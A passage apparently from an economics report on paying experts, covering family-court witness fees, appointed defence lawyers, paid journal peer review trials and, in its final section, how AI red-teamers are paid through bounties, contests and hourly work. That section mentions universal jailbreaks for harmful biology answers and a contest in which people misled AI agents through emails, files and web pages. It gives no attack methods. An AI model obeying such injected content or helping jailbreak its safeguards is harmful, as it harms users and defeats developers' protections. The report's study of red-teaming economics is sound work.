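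The Working Group also reported that 58% of the health professionals worried about being criticised by judges, the press or lawyers in cross-examination, though elsewhere it put the share who blamed poor treatment in court at about 25%. One radiologist refused all new cases after a judge criticised her evidence. But people who had never done the work were more afraid, so some of the fear may come from stories rather than experience. They might accept the existing fee if they could first watch a few hearings, which some courts already arrange.

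The regional figures do not support the view that lower fees produced worse shortages. In 2019 legal aid paid paediatricians £72 an hour if they were based in London and £108 if they were based elsewhere. But 37 people reported a shortage of paediatricians in London, compared with 70 in the North. Of the legal respondents, 72 mainly practised in London and 91 in the North. The pattern was much the same for child psychiatrists, who were paid the same rate everywhere. This evidence is weak, because a London solicitor can send the papers to a doctor in Leeds, and councils can top up the fee.

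The Working Group misread these regional figures when it wrote that Wales had fared best. It divided the number of Welsh complaints by the number of respondents across England and Wales. Fourteen people reported a shortage of paediatricians in Wales, and only 16 respondents mainly practised there.

The Legal Aid Agency could answer much of this from its own files. Solicitors who ask to pay an expert more than the cap can submit other experts' refusals as evidence, so the Agency should have years of records of these refusals. It could check whether paediatric neuroradiologists refused less often once they could charge £180 instead of £136.80. It could also compare criminal cases, where rates rose in 2022, with family cases, where most did not. Unlike a survey, these comparisons would show what experts did when fees changed.

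### Whether the remaining experts are worse

Of the lawyers and judges who answered the Working Group's question about quality, 54% had noticed a decline in expert reports. One possible reason is adverse selection, in which low pay leaves buyers with less able experts. The same experts may also have had less time for each report, or solicitors may have sent them worse instructions. The figure is based on respondents' impressions, since the group did not have anyone compare old reports with new ones. Lawyers may also think less of an expert whose report damaged their client's case.

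Complaints about quality did not closely follow complaints about scarcity. The contrast is clearest between child psychologists and radiologists.

| Expert | Legal respondents who reported a shortage | Legal respondents who reported a decline in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Child psychologist | 65% | 34% |
| Paediatrician | 67% | 26% |
| Child psychiatrist | 67% | 22% |
| Radiologist | 48% | 7% |
| Neuroradiologist | 43% | 4% |

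Radiologists were hard to find, but few lawyers thought their reports had got worse. Perhaps the radiologists who gave up court work were no better than those who stayed. Or perhaps lawyers can tell when a psychologist's report is vague or contradicts itself, but not when a radiologist has read a scan badly. One respondent wrote that the experts were as capable as ever and that the only problem was the wait.

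Psychology may also have a problem that low fees did not cause. In Britain almost anyone can call herself a psychologist, because the law protects only more specific titles such as "clinical psychologist". *Unregulated Experts in Family Court Children Proceedings* (Mosby, 2026) reported that in 2025 the committee that writes family court rules consulted on requiring any expert in a case about children to belong to a regulated profession. Such a rule would exclude some poor experts whatever the fee, but it would also shrink the pool, at least until others replaced them.

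A buyer can even turn away good experts who have offered to work. In the Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' *A forensic examination of legal aid* (2025), forensic scientists complained that the Legal Aid Agency demands three quotes and funds the cheapest, even when the cheapest expert has offered to do less. The Agency says its staff consider an expert's suitability as well as her price, and don't normally ask for other quotes if her rate is within the official table. If the scientists are right, raising the official rate would do little for quality, because the Agency would still choose the lowest bidder.

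Some people in the field say that low fees make the same experts do worse work. According to Solon's *Common ground*, Kay Linnell, a forensic accountant and treasurer of the Expert Witness Institute, said that experts could no longer do a job to their own satisfaction except at their own expense, and that courts were making some wrong decisions as a result. She gave no figures, and nobody has measured the effect for expert witnesses. Economists have come closer to measuring it for another group who work for the courts at low fixed rates.

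### Appointed defence lawyers

American courts must provide a lawyer for any defendant who cannot afford one. Some use salaried public defenders. Others appoint private lawyers and pay them by the case or the hour, usually much less than a private client would. Researchers can study these lawyers' work more easily than experts' reports because every case ends in a recorded result.

In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where courts assigned about one in five poor defendants to the public defenders' office and the rest to appointed private lawyers. Assignment was effectively random, so the two groups of defendants should have been similar. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders made their clients 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence, and reduced their expected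 time in prison by 24%.

These are large effects, but low pay is only one possible cause. Appointed lawyers received flat fees that gave them little reason to spend more time preparing. They also depended on judges for their next appointment, which may have discouraged them from dragging out a case with motions and requests for money. They mostly worked alone, while the defenders worked in teams with their own investigators. Anderson and Heaton measured the combined effect of these differences, and their comparison cannot show how much each contributed or whether the appointed lawyers were less able to begin with.

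Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) took up that last question in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*. They used court records from a large jurisdiction in Texas and found that defendants with appointed lawyers did worse than those who hired their own. Because many lawyers there take both appointed cases and privately paying clients, the researchers could separate differences in which lawyers take low-paid cases from how a given lawyer's results change when the court is paying.

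To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 50% of paying clients have their charges dismissed, compared with 35% of clients with appointed lawyers, a gap of 15 points. Comparing only defendants with similar charges and criminal records reduces the gap to 9 points, so differences between the cases account for 6. Then comparing each lawyer's appointed cases with the same lawyer's private ones reduces it to 7, so differences between the lawyers account for another 2.

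In the real data, most of the gap came from differences between the cases and from differences in the same lawyer's results. Adverse selection, the tendency of weaker lawyers to take appointed work, played a minor part. The tendency of certain paying clients to end up with certain lawyers also explained less of the gap.

The difference within each lawyer's cases looks like moral hazard, with lawyers putting less effort into cases that pay less. It could also partly reflect client differences that court records do not show. Someone who can afford a lawyer may also be able to afford bail, keep her job while awaiting trial and make a better impression on the judge. The researchers could not rule this out completely, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from lawyers' effort.

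If expert witnesses behave like these lawyers, a court that looks only at who accepts its fees will miss most of the damage. It should also ask how many hours the fee covers and whether anyone would notice a hurried report. However, a defence lawyer who settles a case quickly rarely has to explain herself in public, whereas an expert who has skipped half the papers may have to admit it under cross-examination. Cross-examination puts some experts off court work, but it also gives the others a reason to do it properly.

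### Experts who favour the side that pays

Large fees create a different problem when one side in a case chooses the expert. A lawyer wants an expert who will help her client win, and she can interview several before hiring one. Experts who are willing to overstate the evidence get more work, and some make a career of it.

Expert evidence can be misleading even if every expert is honest. Suppose ten accountants would value a business at £1 million, £2 million and so on up to £10 million. At a modest fee, only the three who would say £4 million, £5 million and £7 million are willing to testify. The seller's lawyer hires the one who says £7 million and the buyer's lawyer hires the one who says £4 million. If a higher fee attracts all ten, the judge hears valuations of £10 million and £1 million instead. The higher fee makes the evidence worse because the lawyers choosing the experts don't want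 an accurate answer.

For a BBC *Panorama* programme, a reporter posed as a man representing himself in court and asked experts for dishonest reports. Only one of the nine experts featured refused, according to Solon. This shows that a client who wants a false report can find one, but not that most experts are dishonest, because the programme presumably chose the experts who made the best television.

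Richard Posner, an economist and longtime federal appeals judge, argued in *The Law and Economics of the Economic Expert Witness* (1999) that people exaggerated the problem of expert bias. An expert who testifies often leaves a public record that opposing lawyers can search for contradictions, and she can lose future work if a judge criticizes her. But this protects the court only if hiring an expert with a reputation for bias hurts the lawyers who do it, and they may benefit if juries rarely notice the bias.

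Posner suggested that lawyers should have to name every expert they approached before choosing one. If one side hired the first economist it asked and the other hired the twentieth, a jury could take that into account. He also favoured neutral experts appointed by the court, and proposed that the two sides' experts agree on who this should be, much as parties in arbitration often pick a neutral chair. This was meant to answer the usual objection that a judge who does not understand the subject cannot tell who is neutral. The two experts know their field, and neither would accept someone who obviously favoured the other side.

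American judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706, but rarely do. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 20% had ever appointed an expert, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of those who gave an opinion thought court-appointed experts could be helpful in some cases. The questionnaires went out in 1988, so practice may have changed, particularly after the Supreme Court told judges in 1993 to check whether expert evidence is reliable.

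Payment was one obstacle to appointing experts, though not the most common. Of the 81 judges whom Cecil and Willging asked why appointments were so rare, 50 said that few cases called for such an unusual step, and 39 mentioned respect for the system in which each side presents its own evidence. Difficulty finding a suitable expert came third, and difficulty securing the expert's fee came fourth. Judges who had made appointments reported little trouble finding people, largely because they used their own contacts. The fee was a particular problem when one of the parties was poor.

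A neutral expert would often do the most good in cases where a party cannot afford its own. Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert just once, 13 did so because at least one side had offered no expert evidence, usually for lack of money. The judge could have ruled for the side that had an expert, but was uneasy about letting money decide the case. The court still had to find someone to pay for independent advice. It could ask the richer side to pay the whole fee, but that side might well resent this if the expert then helped its opponent.

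Cecil and Willging also found that an appointed expert's evidence strongly influences the outcome of a case, so it is especially important that the expert is good. A judge may accept a neutral expert's mistake because nobody in the courtroom knows enough to challenge it, whereas two partisan experts can expose each other's mistakes. England's family courts take a similar risk when all the parties share one expert. The parents of the baby with the fractured skull do not have to worry that the council has hired a radiologist who always blames parents, but if the only radiologist who accepts £108 an hour misreads the scan, they may have no other radiologist to point out the mistake.

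## Paying reviewers who used to work for nothing

Most academic journals pay their referees nothing and depend on people who review out of duty, out of curiosity or to stay on good terms with an editor. These reviewers are getting harder to find. In a survey of 139 editors of Australian journals, 55% said that finding reviewers was a significant or very significant challenge, according to The Conversation's *The peer review system is breaking down* (2026). Some had sent 30 or more invitations to get two reviews. A few journals have tried paying. Since many of their referees would have worked for nothing, these trials can show whether a modest fee attracts new reviewers and whether it deters people who used to review out of duty.

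### $250 at a medical journal

From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between offering $250 to everyone it invited to review a research article and offering no payment. It sent 715 invitations and paid only reviewers who delivered a report. Cotton, Alam and colleagues published the main results in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) and the quality scores in a conference abstract, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*. The NeuroDojo blog post *A test of pay for peer review* (2025) reports the figures for reviews that arrived within two weeks.

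| | No fee | $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 144 (47.8%) | 218 (52.7%) |
| Review completed | 127 (42.2%) | 206 (49.8%) |
| Completed within two weeks | about 32% | about 42% |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptances is small enough to be chance. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 12. The evidence that the fee produced more completed reviews is somewhat stronger. The extra reviews came partly from the additional acceptances and partly because more of those who accepted delivered a report (94% with the fee, compared with 88% without it).

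If the fee deterred nobody, the results also give a rough idea of the lowest fee people would accept. Of every 100 people invited, about 48 would review for nothing, another five wanted a fee of up to $250, and the other 47 wanted more than $250 or had no time whatever the fee.

The trial was rather small for an effect of this size. Maslove and Cotton (2025) calculated in the supplement to *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* that they could reliably detect a rise in completed reviews of about 9 to 11 points, but the actual rise was under 8. The six-month trial also had only about a dozen two-week blocks, so a big medical conference or a bad flu season during one or two of them could have distorted the comparison.

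### The price of one more review

The journal pays everyone who delivers, including those who would have done it for nothing. Out of 100 people invited with the fee, 53 accept. If everyone who accepts also delivers, the journal pays them $13,250. Without the fee, 48 would have accepted, so the journal has spent $13,250 to get five more reviewers, or $2,650 for each additional reviewer.

In general, if a fee F raises the share of people who deliver from q to p, then

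cost of each additional review = F × p ÷ (p − q)

With the actual completion rates, 100 invitations cost about $12,440 and bring 7.6 more reviews, at about $1,640 each. That is still more than six times the fee, because about 85% of the money goes to people who would have reviewed anyway. The estimate is very uncertain: each extra review would cost about $830 if the true gain were 15 percentage points, near the top of the plausible range, but more than $12,000 if it were one point.

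A journal could save most of this money by offering the fee only to people who had already refused to review for free, but referees would soon learn to refuse the first invitation.

Cotton and colleagues estimated that paying for every review would cost *Critical Care Medicine* nearly $150,000 a year. Cotton said in Chagas's *Peer review in the spotlight* (2025) that the benefits were probably too small to justify the cost for most journals, but that paying might make sense in a pandemic, when speed matters more.

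When few people would do the work unpaid, q is close to zero, so the buyer spends little on people who would have come anyway, and each additional expert costs not much more than the fee. This makes $1,640 for a $250 job a poor guide to the cost of recruiting AI auditors, who mostly expect to be paid. But a buyer who raises an existing fee also pays the increase to experts who would have accepted the old one, which again makes each additional expert more expensive.

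### Cash and deadlines at an economics journal

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first had six weeks to submit a report and the second had four. The third also had four weeks but received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would post referees' turnaround times publicly.

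The shorter deadline produced the biggest improvement, cutting the median time from 48 days to 36. It cost the journal nothing, and referees who missed it faced no penalty. The $100 payment cut another eight days. Public posting had a smaller effect, though it worked particularly well on tenured professors, who responded less to cash and deadlines. Reminders also helped.

Economists offered $100 returned their reviews eight days sooner, while reviewers offered $250 by the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* returned theirs one day sooner. The economists had to meet a deadline to get the money, whereas the medical journal paid for any completed review. Its reviewers were also much faster to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

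None of the three changes had much effect on how many economists agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. At both journals, a modest fee did more to make reviewers deliver their reports, or deliver them sooner, than to recruit new reviewers. A fee of $100 or $250 may therefore be worth paying to an editor whose reviewers are late, but it is unlikely to help much in finding reviewers.

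### Five days instead of 38 at a biology journal

*Biology Open* reported a much larger change. The journal recruited 80 reviewers for a scheme called Fast & Fair, which two of its ten academic editors tried in the second half of 2024. Some reviewers received £220 per manuscript and had one business day to accept or decline. Others received £600 a quarter and had to review every manuscript sent to them, up to three, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025). All reviewers had to report within four working days.

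*Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports that the 20 manuscripts in the pilot received a first decision after an average of 4.6 working days. The comparable figure for unpaid review was 38 days, according to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, which quotes a report in *Nature*. The quarterly retainer was worse value than the fee per manuscript. A retained reviewer costs £200 a manuscript if the journal sends three in a quarter, but £300 if it sends two and £600 if it sends one.

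The results can't be attributed to the fee alone, because the journal changed several things at once. Editors had a list of reviewers under contract, so they no longer had to search for willing ones. The deadline was very short, and the economics trial suggests that deadlines alone can save a good deal of time. The journal also chose the two editors rather than assigning manuscripts at random, and those editors may have been unusually quick or keen. To isolate the fee's effect, *Biology Open* would have needed a second pool of reviewers with the same contracts and deadlines but no pay. It would also have been informative to see whether hardly anyone joined that pool.

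The journal made the scheme its default in spring 2025. Over that year, reviewers accepted 67% of Fast & Fair invitations, compared with 23% of conventional ones, and 98% of those who accepted delivered a review, compared with 87%, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. At those rates, an editor needs about three invitations to get two reviews under the scheme and about ten without it.

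However, people in the Fast & Fair pool had already agreed to review quickly for £220 before being invited. Anyone who disliked the terms had stayed out of the pool, so their refusals do not appear in the 67%. A critique of the pilot on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on papers before formal publication, asked how many people the journal had approached and why any had declined. Without those numbers, nobody can compare the 67% with the 53% at *Critical Care Medicine*, where editors invited whoever suited the manuscript.

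The manuscripts differed as well. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explained that after the change, conventional review was mainly for papers transferred from sister journals and papers on subjects that none of the contracted reviewers knew well. It probably takes longer to find reviewers for an obscure subject whether or not the journal pays. But this cannot account for the whole improvement, because the median time to a first decision after review for all the journal's papers fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 in 2025.

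### Small payments and crowding out

Economists have reason to worry that volunteers may do worse work when paid a small amount than when paid nothing. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students a 50-question intelligence test. Students paid nothing for correct answers got about 28 right. Those paid a tenth of a shekel (a few American cents) per correct answer got about 23 right, while those paid one or three shekels got more than 34.

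They found something similar among school pupils who collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised collected about 154, and pairs promised 10% collected about 219, still less than the unpaid pairs. The researchers funded these payments themselves rather than taking them out of the donations.

A third experiment suggested that the damage can last. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini persuaded some day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

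If fees affected referees this way, acceptances at *Critical Care Medicine* should have dropped when the letter offered money. They rose slightly, and the figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 3 points. The economics trial also showed little sign of the lasting damage seen among the parents in Haifa. After the cash payments ended, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline.

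Neither trial tested a token payment, though, and the Israeli students reacted badly only to the smallest payment. In a 2025 proposal on publishing costs, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assumed that a review takes six hours. At that pace, $250 is about $42 an hour, which is low for a doctor but hardly insulting. A $20 voucher might work less well than offering no payment.

The figures also show only the net effect of a fee on how many people accept. Suppose 48 of every 100 people would review for nothing. If a fee put off six of them and attracted 11 others, 53 would accept, the same as if it had put off nobody and attracted five. But in the first case the journal would have replaced six people willing to review for nothing with people who came for the money. Something like this happened in Uganda, where advertising higher earnings put off women who had volunteered before.

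### Cost, haste and conflicts of interest

Journals that pay reviewers have to pay for reviews of rejected papers too, but only published papers bring in fees from authors. Vines and Mudditt (2021), in *What's Wrong with Paying for Peer Review?*, calculated that a $450 fee would add $3,960 to the cost of each published article, which implies nearly nine reviews per published article. The added cost is lower at less selective journals. *Biology Open* accepted 59% of the papers reviewed under Fast & Fair, so if each had two reviewers at £220, the fees came to about £750 per accepted paper. Administration adds to the cost of the fees. PREreview's critics put the cost of the small pilot at more than £2,000 per manuscript, and expected £500 to £1,000 in the long run.

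Authors can cover such costs if enough of them are willing to pay. Advances.in, which publishes a psychology journal, charges authors £1,950 after acceptance and pays referees $100 a review. More than 500 reviewers have registered, but it has published only 50 papers in four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026). Its founder, Jonas Kunst, said persuading authors to risk publishing in an unfamiliar journal was harder than attracting reviewers.

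Research funders could also help pay reviewers. Under one option in the NIH proposal, grant holders could spend up to $3,000 per article instead of $2,000 if the journal paid its reviewers and published their reports, according to the University of Utah's *NIH proposes new limits on allowable publication costs*. The NIH based the extra $1,000 on a rate of $50 an hour, or $300 a review, plus administration. That would pay for about three reviews per published article, which may be enough for *Biology Open* but is far too little for a journal that needs nine reviews for each article it publishes.

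Pagliaro, Della Pina and Ciriminna (2026), in *Ending the Peer Review Crisis*, argue that scholars will increasingly refuse to review unless they are paid. Rohlfing (2026), in *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?*, doubts that the early successes would last if every journal paid. He would put a single paid review ahead of his other reviews, but he could not prioritize them all. The economics trial offers some reassurance, since referees who received cash from one journal did not become slower at others. But it could not show what would happen if all journals paid at once, because reviewers' time would still be limited.

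Researchers have accused six large publishers of colluding to eliminate pay for peer review. In June 2026, they asked a US appeals court to revive their case (Koenig, 2026, *Academics Ask 2nd Circ. To Revive Publisher Conspiracy Suit*). The publishers replied in September that the case is based on ethical guidelines that do not reflect a conspiracy (Perlman, 2026, *Academic Publishers Tell 2nd Circ. Antitrust Case Fell Short*).

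Critics also fear that paid reviewers will rush. At *Critical Care Medicine*, paid reports arrived slightly sooner and editors rated them just as highly. At *Biology Open*, editors gave fewer low scores to reports from the fast scheme than to conventional ones. But in the pilot, editors scored reports on a scale with only three levels and, as PREreview's critics pointed out, apparently knew which reports came from the scheme. In 2025 reviewers also lost their £220 if the editor judged a report inadequate, which might have made editors hesitate to give low scores. Gorelick cites the journal's steady overall acceptance rate of 33% to 35% as evidence that reviewing remained rigorous, but this evidence is weak because a journal can accept the same proportion of papers while missing more of their mistakes.

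Paying a fee for each report could also tempt people to submit reports written by AI. Some of the Australian editors had already received vague and confusing reviews that appeared to be AI-written. The medical trial ended in March 2024, when language models were much weaker, so its quality scores are weak evidence against this risk.

A referee who gets the same fee whatever she recommends has no direct reason to be lenient. She might still try to please an editor who decides whether to invite her again, and a journal that charges authors only on acceptance earns more if its referees approve more papers. *Biology Open* showed no sign of such leniency in 2025, when it accepted 59% of papers after paid review and 61% after conventional review. Times Higher Education's opinion article *Amid high profits and falling wages, peer reviewers must be paid* argues that pay would reduce conflicts of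 interest by enlarging the pool of reviewers. Whether pay enlarges the pool depends on the scheme, since *Biology Open*'s editors can choose only reviewers under contract.

### Who the extra reviewers are

Neither of the two randomised trials established whether the reviewers attracted by the fee were more or less expert than those who would have reviewed anyway. The trial at *Critical Care Medicine* only compared the quality of all the paid reports with that of all the unpaid ones. If 42.2% of the people offered money would have delivered a report without it, about 175 of the 206 paid reports would have arrived regardless, and there is no way to identify the 31 or so that the fee added.

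If those 31 reports had scored 20 points below the rest, the average for all the paid reports would have fallen by only 3 points. Editors rated just 205 of the 333 reports, and the scores varied widely, so the trial could easily have missed a difference that small. It could also have missed that the additional reports were excellent. The middle half of the scores ran from 66 to 90 for paid reports and from 70 to 85 for unpaid ones. The wider spread for paid reports could mean that the fee attracted both better and worse reviewers, or it could be chance.

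The scale may be too coarse to identify the best reviewers. Under Maslove and Cotton's instructions, most decent reviews score between 71 and 80, and scores above 90 are reserved for reports that make an exceptional contribution, such as noticing an important problem that everyone else missed. Few reports in a trial of this size will make such a contribution.

In the economics trial, tenured professors were less sensitive to cash than other referees, so a modest fee may shift the mix towards junior people. That need not lower quality, because someone with a recent PhD may know the methods in a paper better than a professor does. Junior researchers may also need the money more. *Biology Open* requires a PhD and prefers at least five years' research experience after it, according to its publisher, The Company of Biologists. But minimum requirements exclude only the least experienced and give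 the most sought-after people no extra reason to sign up.

The editors of *Critical Care Medicine* could learn more without running another trial. They know who received each invitation letter, so they could compare the publication records and seniority of those who accepted with and without the fee. They could also have specialists read the reports, without knowing which reviewers were paid, and count the serious flaws each reviewer caught.

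## Paying AI red-teamers by the hour, by contract or by the find

Journals that pay their reviewers usually pay the same whether or not a reviewer finds a mistake. AI developers often pay red-teamers, who try to make a model fail, only when they succeed. If there is nothing to find, the developer saves money but the red-teamer has searched without pay. The people who accept these terms may differ a good deal from those who would do the same work for a wage.

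### Who bears the risk of finding nothing

A red-teamer on an hourly wage gets paid even for a week in which they find nothing, so the developer bears all the risk. Under a fixed contract, the developer still pays if the search finds nothing, but the red-teamer loses out if the work takes longer than planned. A bug bounty pays only for qualifying reports, so the red-teamer bears the risk of finding nothing. Contests add another risk, because someone who finds a fault may still lose to people who found more faults or found them sooner.

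Suppose a specialist thinks she has a 10% chance of earning a $25,000 bounty in ten days. She would earn $2,500 on average, or $250 a day. If she could earn $2,000 a day elsewhere, she gives up $20,000 to make the attempt and would need an 80% chance of success to break even. She would also need savings, since she has a 35% chance of earning nothing from ten such attempts, or 100 days of work.

If p is her chance of success, B the bounty and d the number of days, and r and v are again the daily value of her best alternative and of the work itself, she should enter when

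p × B ≥ d × (r − v)

A security engineer who enjoys puzzles and works on them in the evenings gives up no paid work, so for him r − v may be close to zero or negative. He might enter even with a 1% chance of winning, and so might a student who hopes a win will get her a job.

If the developer pays only the first person to succeed, each new entrant lowers everyone else's chance of being paid. With five entrants who would each succeed 10% of the time working alone, each person's expected reward falls from $250 a day to about $205, and with twenty it falls to about $110.

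When the buyer cannot judge experts' ability, a bounty sorts them better than a flat fee. Suppose one expert has a 90% chance of earning the $25,000 bounty in ten days and another has a 2% chance, and both could earn $1,000 a day elsewhere. The first can expect $2,250 a day from the bounty and the second $50, so only the first enters. A flat fee of $1,000 a day would attract both. This sorting works only if experts can judge their own chances. Overconfident people will enter too, but the developer loses little beyond the time spent reading their reports.

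### Current rates and rules

Hourly work is the safest option for a red-teamer but may pay little. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) advertises part-time remote work in the United States at a rate printed as "$3545/hr", presumably $35 to $45. Claru wants applicants with a background in security research, journalism or law. Most testers work three to five sessions a week of three or four hours each, so they would earn $315 to $900 a week. An eight-hour day would pay $280 to $360, a small fraction of what evaluators and developers pay their own staff, but more than the specialist above could expect from her bounty.

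Developers also hire experts directly. According to Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties*, OpenAI paid invited specialists to look for bad behaviour in GPT-4 before releasing it that year. OpenAI does not appear to have published what it pays such specialists now.

Bounties for safety flaws are fairly new. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that when Anthropic began testing one in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. These bounties are mostly for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its developer has tried to block. A jailbreak is "universal" if it works for a wide range of questions.

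Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed harmful information about biology. Anthropic sets the amount on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion. Red-teamers must apply, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a model for testing and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, offered $25,000 to the first person who could get the model to answer all five test questions with a single prompt. OpenAI invited or vetted every entrant, and everything they found was confidential. OpenAI might give smaller awards for partial successes but did not promise any. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used ten questions and promised a further $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts.

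In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public. It covers faults such as outsiders hijacking an AI agent to leak a user's data, but not jailbreaks. It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google pays up to $20,000 for security faults in its most important AI products and also excludes jailbreaks, according to the essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

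| Scheme | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety bounty | $35,000 per new universal jailbreak | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty (April to June 2026) | $25,000, for the first success only | Vetted red-teamers under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI's security bounty | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
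| Claru's hourly work | About $45 an hour | Successful job applicants in the US |

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws, such as one that lets an intruder into its systems. In November 2026 it raised the reward for critical flaws in its main products to up to $30,000 and kept a maximum of $100,000 for exceptional ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Well-written reports and loyal service also earn bonuses. Someone who could look for either kind of fault would have good reason to choose security, where the highest payout is 23 times as large.

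The maximum reward is a poor guide to the typical one. Soon after OpenAI's security bounty opened in 2023, the average payout was $1,287.50, but Fortune (2023) found that most rewards were between $200 and $300 and that one was $6,500.

Anthropic's highest reward has risen from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 now. The increase does not necessarily make the work more attractive. If better safeguards cut a specialist's chance of success from 10% to 4% over that time, her expected reward would have fallen from $1,500 to $1,400.

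### Who enters public contests, and who wins

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, runs the best-known public contests, some of them with government institutes. Its month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2025 paid out $171,800, according to Gray Swan (2025). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants.

In a later contest, participants tried to mislead AI agents through the emails, files and web pages the agents read. The developers took part, as did the British institute and its American counterpart (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). The contest lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan has turned it into a regular event, with further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

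Rethink Priorities estimated that conventional bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. Most AI contests with published figures have paid somewhat more per entrant.

| Contest | Entrants | Prize money | Prize money per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first championship, 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | $63 |
| Challenge with the UK institute, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | $171,800 | $86 |
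| Contest on misleading AI agents | 464 | $40,000 | $86 |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | $55,000 | $162 |
| Stormrae's "King Arthur", 2026 | 14,959 | $28,000 | $2 |

The first row comes from Gray Swan (2024). In Anthropic's challenge, four teams shared all the money, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In the King Arthur contest, only five people, or one in 3,000 entrants, won anything, if a press release from the organiser, Stormrae (2026), is right. Entrants could also buy credits, with 70% of the proceeds going into the prize pool, so for many of them the contest was probably more like a lottery than a job.

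Gray Swan's contests have many more successful attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues report that "a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influence" the findings. A sponsor who draws 464 people may therefore be relying on a few dozen or fewer, and could lose much of the contest's value if those few took better-paid work.

Even a successful contestant may earn very little for their time. Forbes reported that Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year. That is less than $10 a challenge. He started for fun, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The article also reports that Gray Swan uses the contestants' attacks to train software that looks for faults automatically, and that investors recently valued the company at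 $200 million.

Some contests offer rewards other than cash. According to the notice Dziemian posted for the 2024 championship, winners would get priority for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. Private bounties do less for a red-teamer's reputation. People in Anthropic's programme are allowed to say they were selected but not what they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A red-teamer who wants to show future employers her skills would be better off in a public contest with a leaderboard.

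Professional teams can rarely afford to work for months for only the chance of a prize. The US defence research agency DARPA addressed this problem in a two-year contest to build AI tools that find and repair software flaws. A year before the final, it paid each of the seven finalists $2 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. Three of them then won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The winners included university researchers and established security firms, as might be expected when every finalist had already earned more than any AI bounty pays.

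### The case for bounties

Open contests are attractive mainly because the organiser doesn't need to know beforehand who is good. A buyer of audits would probably not have approached a young games engineer with no record in AI safety. In conventional security, where bounties are much older, 22 people had each earned more than $1 million through the platform HackerOne by 2022, according to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities suggests that finding such people may be worth more than the faults they report, because they could go on to work as auditors or full-time red-teamers.

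Contests can also be cheap. The entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest made about 272,000 attempts. If each attempt took a minute, paying testers $40 an hour to make the same number would have cost about $181,000, more than four times the prize money. This comparison leaves out the cost of building and running the contest, and hired testers who compared notes might have duplicated fewer attempts. But a developer that just wants many people to attack its model will struggle to hire them for what a contest costs.

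Bounty hunters are also less dependent on the developer than contractors are. A firm that hopes for another contract may hesitate to embarrass its client, but a bounty hunter is paid only for reporting faults. Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties. This incentive is to report a fault to the developer, so it does not help the public much if the hunter has signed an agreement never to mention it.

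### Few payouts and disputed criteria

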